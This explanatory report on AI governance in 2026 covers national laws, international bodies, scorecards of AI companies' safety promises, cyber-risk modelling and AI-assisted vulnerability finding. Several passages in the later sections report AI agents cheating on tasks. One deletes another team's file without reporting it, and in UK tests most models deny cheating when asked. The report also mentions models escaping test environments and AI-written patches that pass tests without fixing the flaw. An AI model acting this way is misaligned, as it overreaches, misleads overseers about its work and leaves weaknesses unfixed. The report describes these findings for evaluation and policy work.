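On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said it would speed up basic, comprehensive AI legislation. The country still had no dedicated national AI law, according to *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) from the business news site Caixin (财新网). The agency also promised safety standards covering AI systems from development to use. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) found no timetable in the reports. The agency had already promised in July to speed up the law, so the November announcement is better evidence of intent than of progress.

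Two weeks later *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theory journal, published an unusually blunt essay, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*. In it, 青原 (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of slipping human constraints. The essay also warned that AI might develop goals people did not intend, and even threaten human survival, during an intelligence explosion, in which it rapidly improves itself. An essay creates no duties, but officials read *Qiushi* for the party's priorities, and it would now be hard for people in China to dismiss loss of control over AI as a foreign worry.

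### South Korea's general law

South Korea has passed a general AI law of the kind China is still planning. The AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, supports the industry and sets requirements for transparency, for "high-impact" uses such as medical care and hiring, and for the safety of very large models. A decree sets the computing threshold for those models at 10²⁶ operations, the same as California's, and adds further conditions.

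The developer of such a model must identify, assess and reduce its risks throughout its life, and have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. It must send the results to the science ministry. In this respect the law resembles the EU's rules more than California's, because a developer answers to a regulator for managing the risk as well as for publishing a plan. But the maximum administrative fine is only 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the ministry promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any. A foreign developer with no office in the country must appoint a local representative if it is large enough.

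### What each international body can do

No international body can order a developer to delay a model. Most gather evidence or set norms, and the one treaty on the list relies on the governments that join it to carry it out.

| Body or process | Role | What it has produced |
|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Set norms | Declarations by governments and the Seoul company commitments |
| International AI Safety Report | Gathers evidence | Full reports in January 2025 and February 2026 |
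| OECD reporting framework | Gathers evidence and encourages common practice | Published answers from developers, beginning with 20 organisations in April 2025 |
| Council of Europe convention | Binds states that ratify it | A treaty, open for signature since September 2024 |
| UN scientific panel | Gathers evidence | Early warnings and a first thematic brief in September 2026 |

At Bletchley in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most capable AI could cause "catastrophic" harm. At the Seoul summit, companies made promises about safety thresholds. The Paris summit in February 2025 focused more on investment and access, and the United States and Britain refused to sign its declaration. Both endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later, but its commitments were voluntary. The summits have been most useful when they gave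 somebody a task with a deadline, as Seoul did with the companies' safety frameworks.

Bletchley also led to the International AI Safety Report. *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report* (Liu and Yuan, 2026) reports that more than 100 experts from over 30 countries and international organisations wrote the 2026 edition under Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner. The report reviews research on what AI can do, the risks and the ways to manage them, and leaves policy to governments. A ministry with few AI specialists can use it to see where experts disagree. A yearly edition goes out of date quickly, so the team also published shorter updates in late 2025.

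The UN General Assembly created its own panel of 40 experts in August 2025. It has a broader membership and mandate, and its yearly findings feed a dialogue open to every UN member. Around the start of July 2026, UN experts warned that AI's abilities were advancing faster than scientific understanding of them, according to 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心. The panel published its first thematic brief on 21 September, examining July's OpenAI incident, as 高 reports. The brief came about two months after the incident, which is fast for a UN body. But the panel can't demand a company's logs, so its account of an incident depends on what others disclose.

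In 2023 the G7 governments agreed a voluntary code of conduct for advanced AI, and in February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, opened a framework for developers to report on how they apply it. Developers answer the same questions about how they identify risks, secure their models, handle incidents and label AI-made content. Their answers are therefore easier to compare than their safety frameworks, which each company organises in its own way. The OECD doesn't audit the answers it publishes, so a well-written report may make a developer look safer than others with better safeguards.

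The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature on 5 September 2024. It enters into force after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three of the Council's members. Each party must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must consider whether to ban some uses. A government may apply the treaty's duties directly to private companies or meet the treaty's aims for them by other means. The treaty exempts activities that protect national security and most research on AI systems that have not been released. Parties report to one another on what they have done, and no court or inspector can fine them.

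China has also started an international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai. Governments signed its founding agreement in July 2026. TC260 wants the organization to help align countries' strategies, rules and technical standards.

### Can shared standards work without shared enforcement?

In the *Qiushi* essay, 青原 blames weak enforcement for much of the gap between international declarations and practice. Countries agree that AI should be safe and fair, but they don't recognise one another's audits or risk categories. According to the essay, a single flaw in a widely used open model harmed companies in dozens of countries in 2026, and conflicting rules on reporting such flaws delayed the response.

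The remedy in *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), from the journal's website 求是网, still leaves enforcement to each state. Governments would choose their own regulatory models but make their rules compatible, and they would build trust by starting with less sensitive work, such as disease monitoring and disaster relief. This approach also suits China because it is helping to write the standards. According to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026), it has led the development of 78 international AI standards and worked with other countries on a guideline for generative AI risks.

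There is a reasonable case for starting this way. Rival governments are unlikely to admit each other's inspectors soon, but their engineers can already agree on how to test a model, and inspectors would need an agreed test anyway. Enforcement without common rules also causes problems. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) reviewed more than 40 regulatory documents and found that a single AI decision can break several laws and bring a penalty under each. It also found that companies get too little practical guidance on carrying out the risk assessments these laws require.

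The objection is that a common test protects nobody if even one developer skips it. Suppose ten countries agree that developers must test whether a model helps with biological weapons before they publish its weights. Nine send inspectors, but the tenth accepts a signed form. A developer there signs without running the test and publishes the weights, so criminals in all ten countries can download the model. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, makes a similar complaint about the White House accord of September 2026, under which no public authority receives reports or imposes sanctions.

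How much this matters depends on the harm. A biased hiring tool harms applicants where an employer uses it, so a country with a good regulator can protect its own applicants even if its neighbours do nothing. Shared standards make that regulator's job easier, and no further coordination is needed. Dangerous model weights that anyone can copy, or an agent that attacks computers abroad, require more than shared standards because the country that suffers may have no authority over the developer.

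In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) proposes that the United States and China slow their race and set up direct channels for companies and researchers to exchange safety information. This arrangement would fall between a standard and an inspectorate. Without a treaty, a company could warn a rival about a new way for a model to escape a test environment, and the rival's engineers could use the warning the same day. But each company would still decide what to share, including those with the most to hide.

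For now, governments enforce rules on foreign developers mainly by controlling access to their markets. The EU can order a Chinese or American developer to withdraw a model from sale in Europe, but it can't recall copies of the weights that people have already downloaded.

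## 2025 and 2026: researchers measure whether the frameworks work

By 2025, companies and governments had written enough promises, frameworks and standards for researchers to start checking them. The promises included the eight commitments that companies began making at the White House in July 2023.

### Scoring the White House promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies that had signed the commitments by July 2024. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect disloyal staff. Two researchers answered every question for every company, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the full team settled the rest.

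The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83% (25 of the 30 points), ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it signed a year after the first group and so had less time to act. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. The members may already have been doing much of what they promised, so the gap doesn't show that joining the association makes a company more careful.

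The averages for single promises varied even more.

| Promise | Average score | What explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-made audio and images | 92% | Half the companies made no such models and got the points automatically; the other half averaged 84% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protect model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

The paper also gives 22.9% as the average for model weights, but only 17% fits the company scores it reports.

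A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company that guards its weights well has a reason not to reveal how. But secrecy can't explain all eleven zeros, because at least one company had disclosed something on each of the three questions about weights. Some of the eleven develop few models of their own and had little to protect. Wang and colleagues blame this on the commitments, which were the same for companies in very different businesses.

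The scoring was sometimes generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting abuse there. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step, since the White House had not defined what "protecting children" required.

The scores also can't show whether the promises changed anything. A company that had red-teamed its models since 2022 gets the same point as one that started because of its promise. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies should report, for instance six months after making a promise, what they have done to keep it and whether they would have done it anyway.

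### Grading the developers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on more than their promises. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked a panel of experts to grade the companies on 37 indicators in six areas, and published the latest grades in July 2026.

| Area | Indicators | Best grade | Companies that failed |
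|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | 0 |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | 4 |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B- | 2 |
| Current harms | 9 | B- | 2 |
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | 4 |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | 6 |

The companies did best at publishing information and worst at existential safety, meaning preparation for AI that could threaten humanity. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4. OpenAI followed with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). The panel put OpenAI first for risk assessment because it ran a broader range of tests and worked with more outside testers. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. According to Axios, the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or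 dropped earlier promises to pause.

Mistral came last, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) contrasts this with the European Union's lead in regulation. The AI Office could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until a few weeks after the grades came out, so it is too early to conclude that the EU's law has failed, and the next edition will be a fairer test.

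The index and the White House study place the same three companies at the top, in a different order. Both reward companies for publishing documents, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. A letter grade also combines many judgements about what matters. A reader who cares mostly about biased hiring tools would give existential safety less weight than the institute does, and might rank the companies differently. eWeek cautions that the grades don't certify how safely any particular model performs.

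### Comparing the frameworks with older standards

To improve a framework, an engineer needs to know what it lacks, which a grade alone doesn't show. In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) compared the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with general standards such as ISO 31000 and specialised ones such as the risk management standard for medical devices. The team, which included researchers from Oxford University and from SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, did not score the frameworks. It chose these five because they were among the oldest.

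They found useful material in both the developers' frameworks and general risk management standards. The frameworks contain capability thresholds, incident reporting and outside testing, which the standards rarely mention. Developers can also revise a framework within weeks, whereas ISO reviews its standards every five years. But the frameworks often omit basics such as what the developer means by risk, why it set a threshold at a particular level, and how it translates a test result into a likelihood and a severity. Most are also vague about whether the staff responsible for managing risk will get enough money and people.

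In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, published in April 2026, Ziosi and colleagues reviewed the research on each stage of risk management and sorted the problems by cause. Some exist because scientists don't yet agree on an answer, others because AI developers' practices conflict with established risk management, and the rest because organisations don't do what everyone agrees they should. This last group should be the easiest for a regulator or auditor to correct. For example, developers have known for years how to document a model's intended uses and limits, but many do so inconsistently, and most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

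The 2025 comparison recommends details that future standards should require developers to specify. The table applies the main recommendations to a developer worried about attacks on hospitals.

| Stage | What the developer should spell out | A question it would have to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The reason for each threshold, and the likelihood and severity it represents | Why does this level of hacking skill call for stronger safeguards, and not a lower one? |
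| Identification | How it searches for dangers that are not already on its list | Could the model harm a hospital without anyone breaking in? |
| Analysis | How the results of several tests combine into an estimate of risk | Does a perfect score in a cyber range mean one more attack a year, or a hundred? |
| Evaluation | Who takes part in the decision, and what they do when the evidence is weak | Will the release go ahead if the tests are inconclusive? |
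| Mitigation | How much risk remains, and whether benefits can justify it | How many attacks will still succeed once the filter is on? |

Developers can't answer the last two questions properly without a stated risk tolerance. Suppose a developer estimates that its safeguards will cut successful attacks from 40 a year to four. If it has not decided beforehand how many it would tolerate, its executives decide whether four is acceptable after seeing the estimate, with a launch date approaching.

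Developers have some reasons for not stating their risk tolerance as a number. Their estimates are so uncertain that a precise figure could give a false impression of control, and a company that publicly accepted four attacks a year would have that statement used against it in court after the first. The uncertainty is a reason to state a range or describe the tolerance in words. Either would be acceptable under the 2025 comparison if the developer justified the choice. The legal worry is a good reason to let a public body set the figure. In either case, someone would need a method for estimating how much harm a model is likely to cause.

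### Putting numbers on cyberattacks

SaferAI has published one such method. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) to espionage by the most capable states. For each kind, they estimated the number of attackers, how many attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt causes. Multiplying these estimates gives an expected loss in dollars per year.

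The researchers break the attack into steps to estimate its chance of success. They use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network, moving from one machine to another and stealing data. They keep only the tactics whose failure would end the attack. An expert then estimates how likely each step is to succeed, given that the previous one did.

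Small improvements at each step add up quickly. In an invented attack with five steps, suppose that AI raises the chance of success at each step from 50% to 60%. The chance that the whole attack succeeds then rises from about 3% to about 8%:

0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03, and 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08

If AI also increases the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage by a fifth each, the expected loss is 4.3 times as high, although no single estimate has changed by more than a fifth. Errors multiply in the same way, so an expert whose eight estimates are each a fifth too high will overstate the risk more than fourfold.

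The researchers first built a baseline for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help, using police and government data, security companies' reports and past cases. They then needed to connect the risk to something developers already measure. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) had pointed out that no cybersecurity benchmark linked its scores to concrete threats, such as a model carrying out a ransomware attack by itself.

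Murray and colleagues chose two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench contains 40 hacking puzzles, which they ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench contains 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. They asked experts to imagine that criminals had an AI model able to solve a particular task and all the easier ones, and to estimate how each part of the attack would change. When a developer releases a new model, anyone can use its benchmark score to look up the estimated risk.

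The human experts studied one scenario, in which a criminal gang uses ransomware against a small business. The team approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine accepted. Each had to make about 50 estimates, giving a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a level of confidence for each one. They then discussed their differences in an online workshop and estimated again. A computer drew many random values from the experts' ranges and combined them to show how widely the total risk might vary, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation.

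The process takes weeks or months, so for the other eight scenarios the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five experts. They tested this method on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts expected AI to increase the total risk far more than the simulated experts did, in some cases by more than ten times as much. The results for the other scenarios may therefore be too low.

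In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of October 2025 increased the expected loss, most of all for amateur phishing. This finding is uncertain because neither benchmark tests how well a model can deceive people. The expected loss fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware against large companies, for two reasons. The simulated experts thought that unreliable AI tools might slow a skilled attacker down. They also gave narrower ranges than the baseline did, and these left out the rare, very expensive attacks that raise an average. The narrower ranges are a flaw in the method, so the result doesn't show that AI has made large companies safer.

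The nine human experts disagreed widely, especially about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage. Their disagreement about these grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline without AI, and another gave the same answer for every task. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

Publishing the numbers is still useful. Two experts who both call a risk "significant" may not notice that they disagree until one estimates 50 attackers and the other 5,000. They can then look for evidence about the number of attackers. The model also shows that none of the four factors explains most of the increase in risk across the scenarios, so defenders who only make attacks less likely to succeed could still face more attacks.

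The risk model has two limitations for a developer deciding on a release in late 2026. First, the best AI in the study had solved 55% of Cybench, and AI has become much better at hacking since then. The researchers' other case, in which AI can solve every task in both benchmarks, is probably the better guide now. Second, the researchers assume that criminals have full access to an AI's dangerous abilities, as they would with a jailbreak or a modified open-weight model, so the risk model doesn't measure how much a developer's safeguards reduce the risk. Researchers could add an estimate of the share of attackers whom the safeguards stop, but someone would first have to measure that share.

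Attackers also change their methods, so any fixed estimate goes out of date. In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) propose updating the estimate continually while an AI system runs, though their paper is mainly theoretical.

### What experts would do first

Until someone measures how well each safeguard works, policymakers can ask specialists which ones they trust. In late 2024, in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues asked 76 specialists to judge the effectiveness and technical feasibility of 27 safeguards. Their fields included AI safety, critical infrastructure, weapons, democracy and discrimination.

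The three measures with the most support were reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, third-party audits before release, and risk assessments before release. More than 60% of the experts agreed with each measure in all four risk areas the survey covered, and more than 40% included each in their preferred combination of measures.

The survey records opinions, and people who work on AI risk may overrate the measures they study or would carry out. The specialists' agreement is still useful because they work in such different fields. All three measures can reveal a danger, but they reduce harm only if somebody acts on the findings. Legislators have adopted them only in part. The three American state laws cover few kinds of incident, and a developer can release a model without waiting for Illinois' yearly audit.

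### From documents to behaviour

A developer's agents might misbehave even if the developer keeps all its promises and publishes an excellent framework. Gray Swan, an AI security start-up, tests agents' behaviour directly. It launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026 with 17 benchmarks, which its own researchers write and run on new models. They keep the test questions private so that models aren't trained on them.

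*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark that measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

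The table compares some of the results with the grades the Future of Life Institute's panel gave the developers in July. The rates for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated | Developer's overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | C |
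| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% | C+ |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% | C |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% | C |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% | F, as xAI |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% | C |

The grades predict the behaviour only roughly. Anthropic has a better grade than OpenAI, but its model cheated about five times as often. Google's three models cheated at rates from 8% to almost 63%. A hospital choosing between Gemini models would learn nothing about this difference from Google's grade or its safety framework. However, a high cheating rate doesn't show that Google broke its framework, which deals with severe dangers, not careless file deletion.

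Gray Swan's numbers have limits too. The company decides what counts as cheating, and it has a commercial interest in showing that AI models need better security. Its home page also mentions a "Meta credit" on the cheating benchmark without explaining what Meta contributed. The cheating score counts a run the same whether the agent deleted a spare file or did something much worse. An agent might also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested.

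A low rate on these tasks may not carry over to others. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that every model in the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests cheated in some runs, and that most of them would not admit it when the testers asked. Deployers should therefore check an agent's activity log as well as the agent's own account of its work.

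Even a perfect test of behaviour would not show whether the frameworks had improved it. None of these studies compares the harm that occurs under a framework with the harm that would have occurred without one. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there was still little evidence on the strengths and weaknesses of voluntary or mandatory rules.

Such a comparison is difficult because developers with detailed frameworks also tend to build the most capable models. Such a developer might have more serious incidents than a smaller rival even if it is more careful. Catastrophes are also too rare for a few years without one to prove much, and developers keep many lesser incidents private.

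Researchers could measure single safeguards more easily. A developer could switch on a new filter for half its accounts, chosen at random, and count how many harmful answers get through in each half. It would be wrong to do this with a filter that blocks help with biological weapons, but the method would work for milder dangers, such as fraudulent messages.

To tell whether a framework affects a company's decisions, outsiders need to know what the company would have done without it. A developer could record its planned release date and safeguards before it tests a model, give the record to an auditor, and publish what it changed after seeing the results. If it released ten models in a row on the planned date with the planned safeguards, the framework probably had little influence on those releases.

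## 2026: AI used to find and repair weaknesses

Safety frameworks and laws try to limit what AI systems do. AI can also reduce risk directly, by finding weaknesses before criminals do in the software that hospitals, banks and water utilities depend on. In 2026, models became so good at this that checking and repairing the flaws took longer than finding them.

### From suspicion to repair

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an attacker crash it, steal data or take over the machine. Older tools search code for known patterns of error or feed a program huge numbers of random inputs. A language model works more like a human researcher. According to Anthropic's description in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Rolls Out Claude Security for AI Vulnerability Scanning*, it reads the source code, follows data from one file to another and looks at how the parts interact. For example,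 two files might each look correct alone, even though one accepts a message of any length and the other copies that message into a space of 256 bytes.

Anthropic launched its main programme for finding and repairing weaknesses with AI on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes some early finds by its model Claude Mythos Preview. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw. Running a faulty line exposes the fault only if the input triggers it.

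A flaw that a model reports is unconfirmed until somebody reproduces it. According to the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic or one of six outside security firms first reproduces the flaw, then reassesses its severity and checks whether a fix already exists. Anthropic then writes privately to the maintainers, the people who look after the code, who are often volunteers if the software is open-source. The maintainers write a patch, and users have to install it. By convention, the finder publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner.

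The counts on the dashboard that Anthropic (2026) keeps for open-source software show where the work piles up.

| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates, before anyone checked them | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, including 3,225 that Anthropic sent directly and that may contain false alarms | 5,087 |
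| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

### Why defenders got access first

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to large technology companies, a bank, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, rather than putting it on general sale. A criminal could use the model's ability to find weaknesses to break into systems, and Anthropic said in May that no developer had safeguards strong enough to prevent such misuse. Verifying users' identities is more useful than filtering their requests, because a request to find the flaw in a program looks much the same whether it comes from the program's owner or a thief.

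The partners reported finding more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the first month, and several told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser. The model also helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer, though one success doesn't show how often it would catch fraud or how many legitimate payments it would delay.

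In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members, including water, power and healthcare organisations. The company expected many other developers to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, which would give defenders only a short head start. In October it moved to three tiers of access, under which vetted security professionals get the most capable models with fewer blocks. OpenAI planned a similar approach for GPT-6 Astra, limiting its strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

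This is a sensible way to release a dangerous ability, but it lets a private company choose who gets protection first. A small water utility outside the programme benefits only if its software supplier is a member and the utility installs the supplier's patches. Anthropic itself suggested that an independent body might eventually be better suited to run such work.

### More flaws than fixes

Researchers record publicly known vulnerabilities in a shared catalogue, each under a CVE number. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the 2026 total passed 100,000 on 13 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. The count comes from VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data and attributes most of the growth to AI. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, and attributed the volume to language models, according to Krebs on Security's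 *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026).

The flaws existed before anyone recorded them, so a longer list doesn't mean that software got worse. VulnCheck also finds that the share of flaws attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%. At that share, if the total doubles, attackers are exploiting about twice as many flaws, or roughly 1,400 instead of 670.

Project Glasswing has drawn criticism because it finds many more flaws than get repaired. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September, although the number of findings had grown by almost 12,000. This comparison understates the repairs. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 patches, including those from maintainers who never answered its report.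 Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) gives the dashboard's September total as 421, so maintainers had patched about 200 more flaws in two months. These figures exclude flaws that partners such as Microsoft fix in their own products.

Even so, at about 100 patches a month, maintainers would need more than three years to deal with the other 4,458 reports, though some will turn out to be false alarms.

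Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a match with another of Anthropic's own findings. This definition doesn't support VulnCheck's view that the rise in duplicates, from 2 to 1,670, is a sign that other people found the flaws while Anthropic delayed reporting them. In September, Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, which is better evidence of delay.

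The complaint about quality is harder to answer. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Anthropic says 94.2% of findings prove real, but this figure covers only the 17% that outside firms have reviewed, and it includes flaws that maintainers decline to fix. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, analysed 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. If a volunteer needs two hours to reject a false report, rejecting those 19 would take about a working week.

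In October Anthropic began offering free scans to open-source projects, which check the results themselves. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that its own staff and partners had reviewed only about 6,000 of 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities. Projects have to opt in, which makes the offer fairer than unsolicited reports, but it shifts the checking, which too few people are available to do, to the maintainers. At launch, Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The free use can also help people write patches. Still, a government or developer that wanted more repairs for its money would probably pay for more maintainers before more scans.

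### Can AI write the patches?

Anthropic's customers used an earlier public model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. These were mostly in their own code, which they could fix without waiting for volunteer maintainers. The figure doesn't show how many of the patches worked.

In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested patches that ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote for six serious and complex flaws. They varied the conditions, such as whether the model had one attempt or a tool that checked each try, and how accurate its information about the flaw was. A patch succeeded only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing what the program did, and few patches met that standard. The models often blocked one route and left another open, or added a check that satisfied the tests without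 removing the cause. The researchers, who work for the security company 1Password, deliberately chose hard cases, and newer models may do better. The results are still a reason not to install AI-written patches automatically, because people may stop looking for what remains of a flaw after a partial fix.

Maintainers will soon have less time as well. From January 2027 Anthropic will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, down from 90, and others after 45. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to turn up in another model's search. Suppose there is a 20% chance each month that someone else finds the same flaw. Over three months, the chance that the secret fails is:

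1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%

Over one month it is 20%. The shorter deadline makes sense if maintainers can meet it. If they can't, criminals can learn about an unfixed flaw from what Anthropic publishes. The company says it will agree to longer deadlines for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and will send a patch with its reports where possible.

### Proofs that a computer can check

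Developers could avoid some of this repair work by proving that a program lacks a whole class of flaws. Tests cover only the inputs that somebody tries. A 16-byte message has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a computer that tried a billion a second would need around 10²² years to test them all. A mathematical proof can cover every value. A program called a proof checker accepts the proof only if each step follows from the ones before, so nobody has to trust the person or model that wrote it.

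Mathematical proofs that software has a given property used to be too expensive for most programs. Experts spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude, in a project with a partner, Theorem, had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases, Claude had to fix a bug before the property was true.

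Each proof guarantees only the property it states. One, for example, shows that test programs built from a library for a type of computer chip can't crash with a memory error. It covers only programs that do one thing at a time and inputs up to a set size. Dosing software at the imaginary waterworks could have such a proof and still order too much chlorine, because the proof rules out only memory errors. People who understand the software have to decide which properties matter and check that the formal statement captures them.

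### Cryptography as a shared duty

A maintainer can repair most software flaws with a patch. But a weakness in a cryptographic algorithm, the mathematics that keeps messages private and proves who sent them, affects every product that uses the algorithm. Replacing it can take years because both ends of a connection have to change.

HAWK was a digital signature method designed to resist quantum computers, and a candidate for a US standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published on 28 July, describes an attack that effectively halves the strength of its keys. This cuts the attacker's work by far more than half. For example, a break that should take 2¹²⁸ steps would take 2⁶⁴, which a machine performing a trillion steps a second would finish in about seven months.

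Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, needed about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing to find an attack on HAWK, which experts had reviewed for two years. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). The model also sped up an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for stored and transmitted data. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* reports that neither result affected a system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought the timing could hardly be better because the world is already choosing replacements for its older algorithms.

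On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which the new US standards for resisting quantum computers use. It relies on the difficulty of certain problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. One paper describes a faster quantum attack on some of these problems, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel called the Cryptography Incident Review Group found that the attack did not break the US standards. The panel expected the attack to improve but advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards. NIST said three days later that it remained confident in them.

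A second set of discoveries involved algorithms already in use. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, the two companies said each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods, but said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards. Both companies will switch to those standards by mid-2027, earlier than planned.

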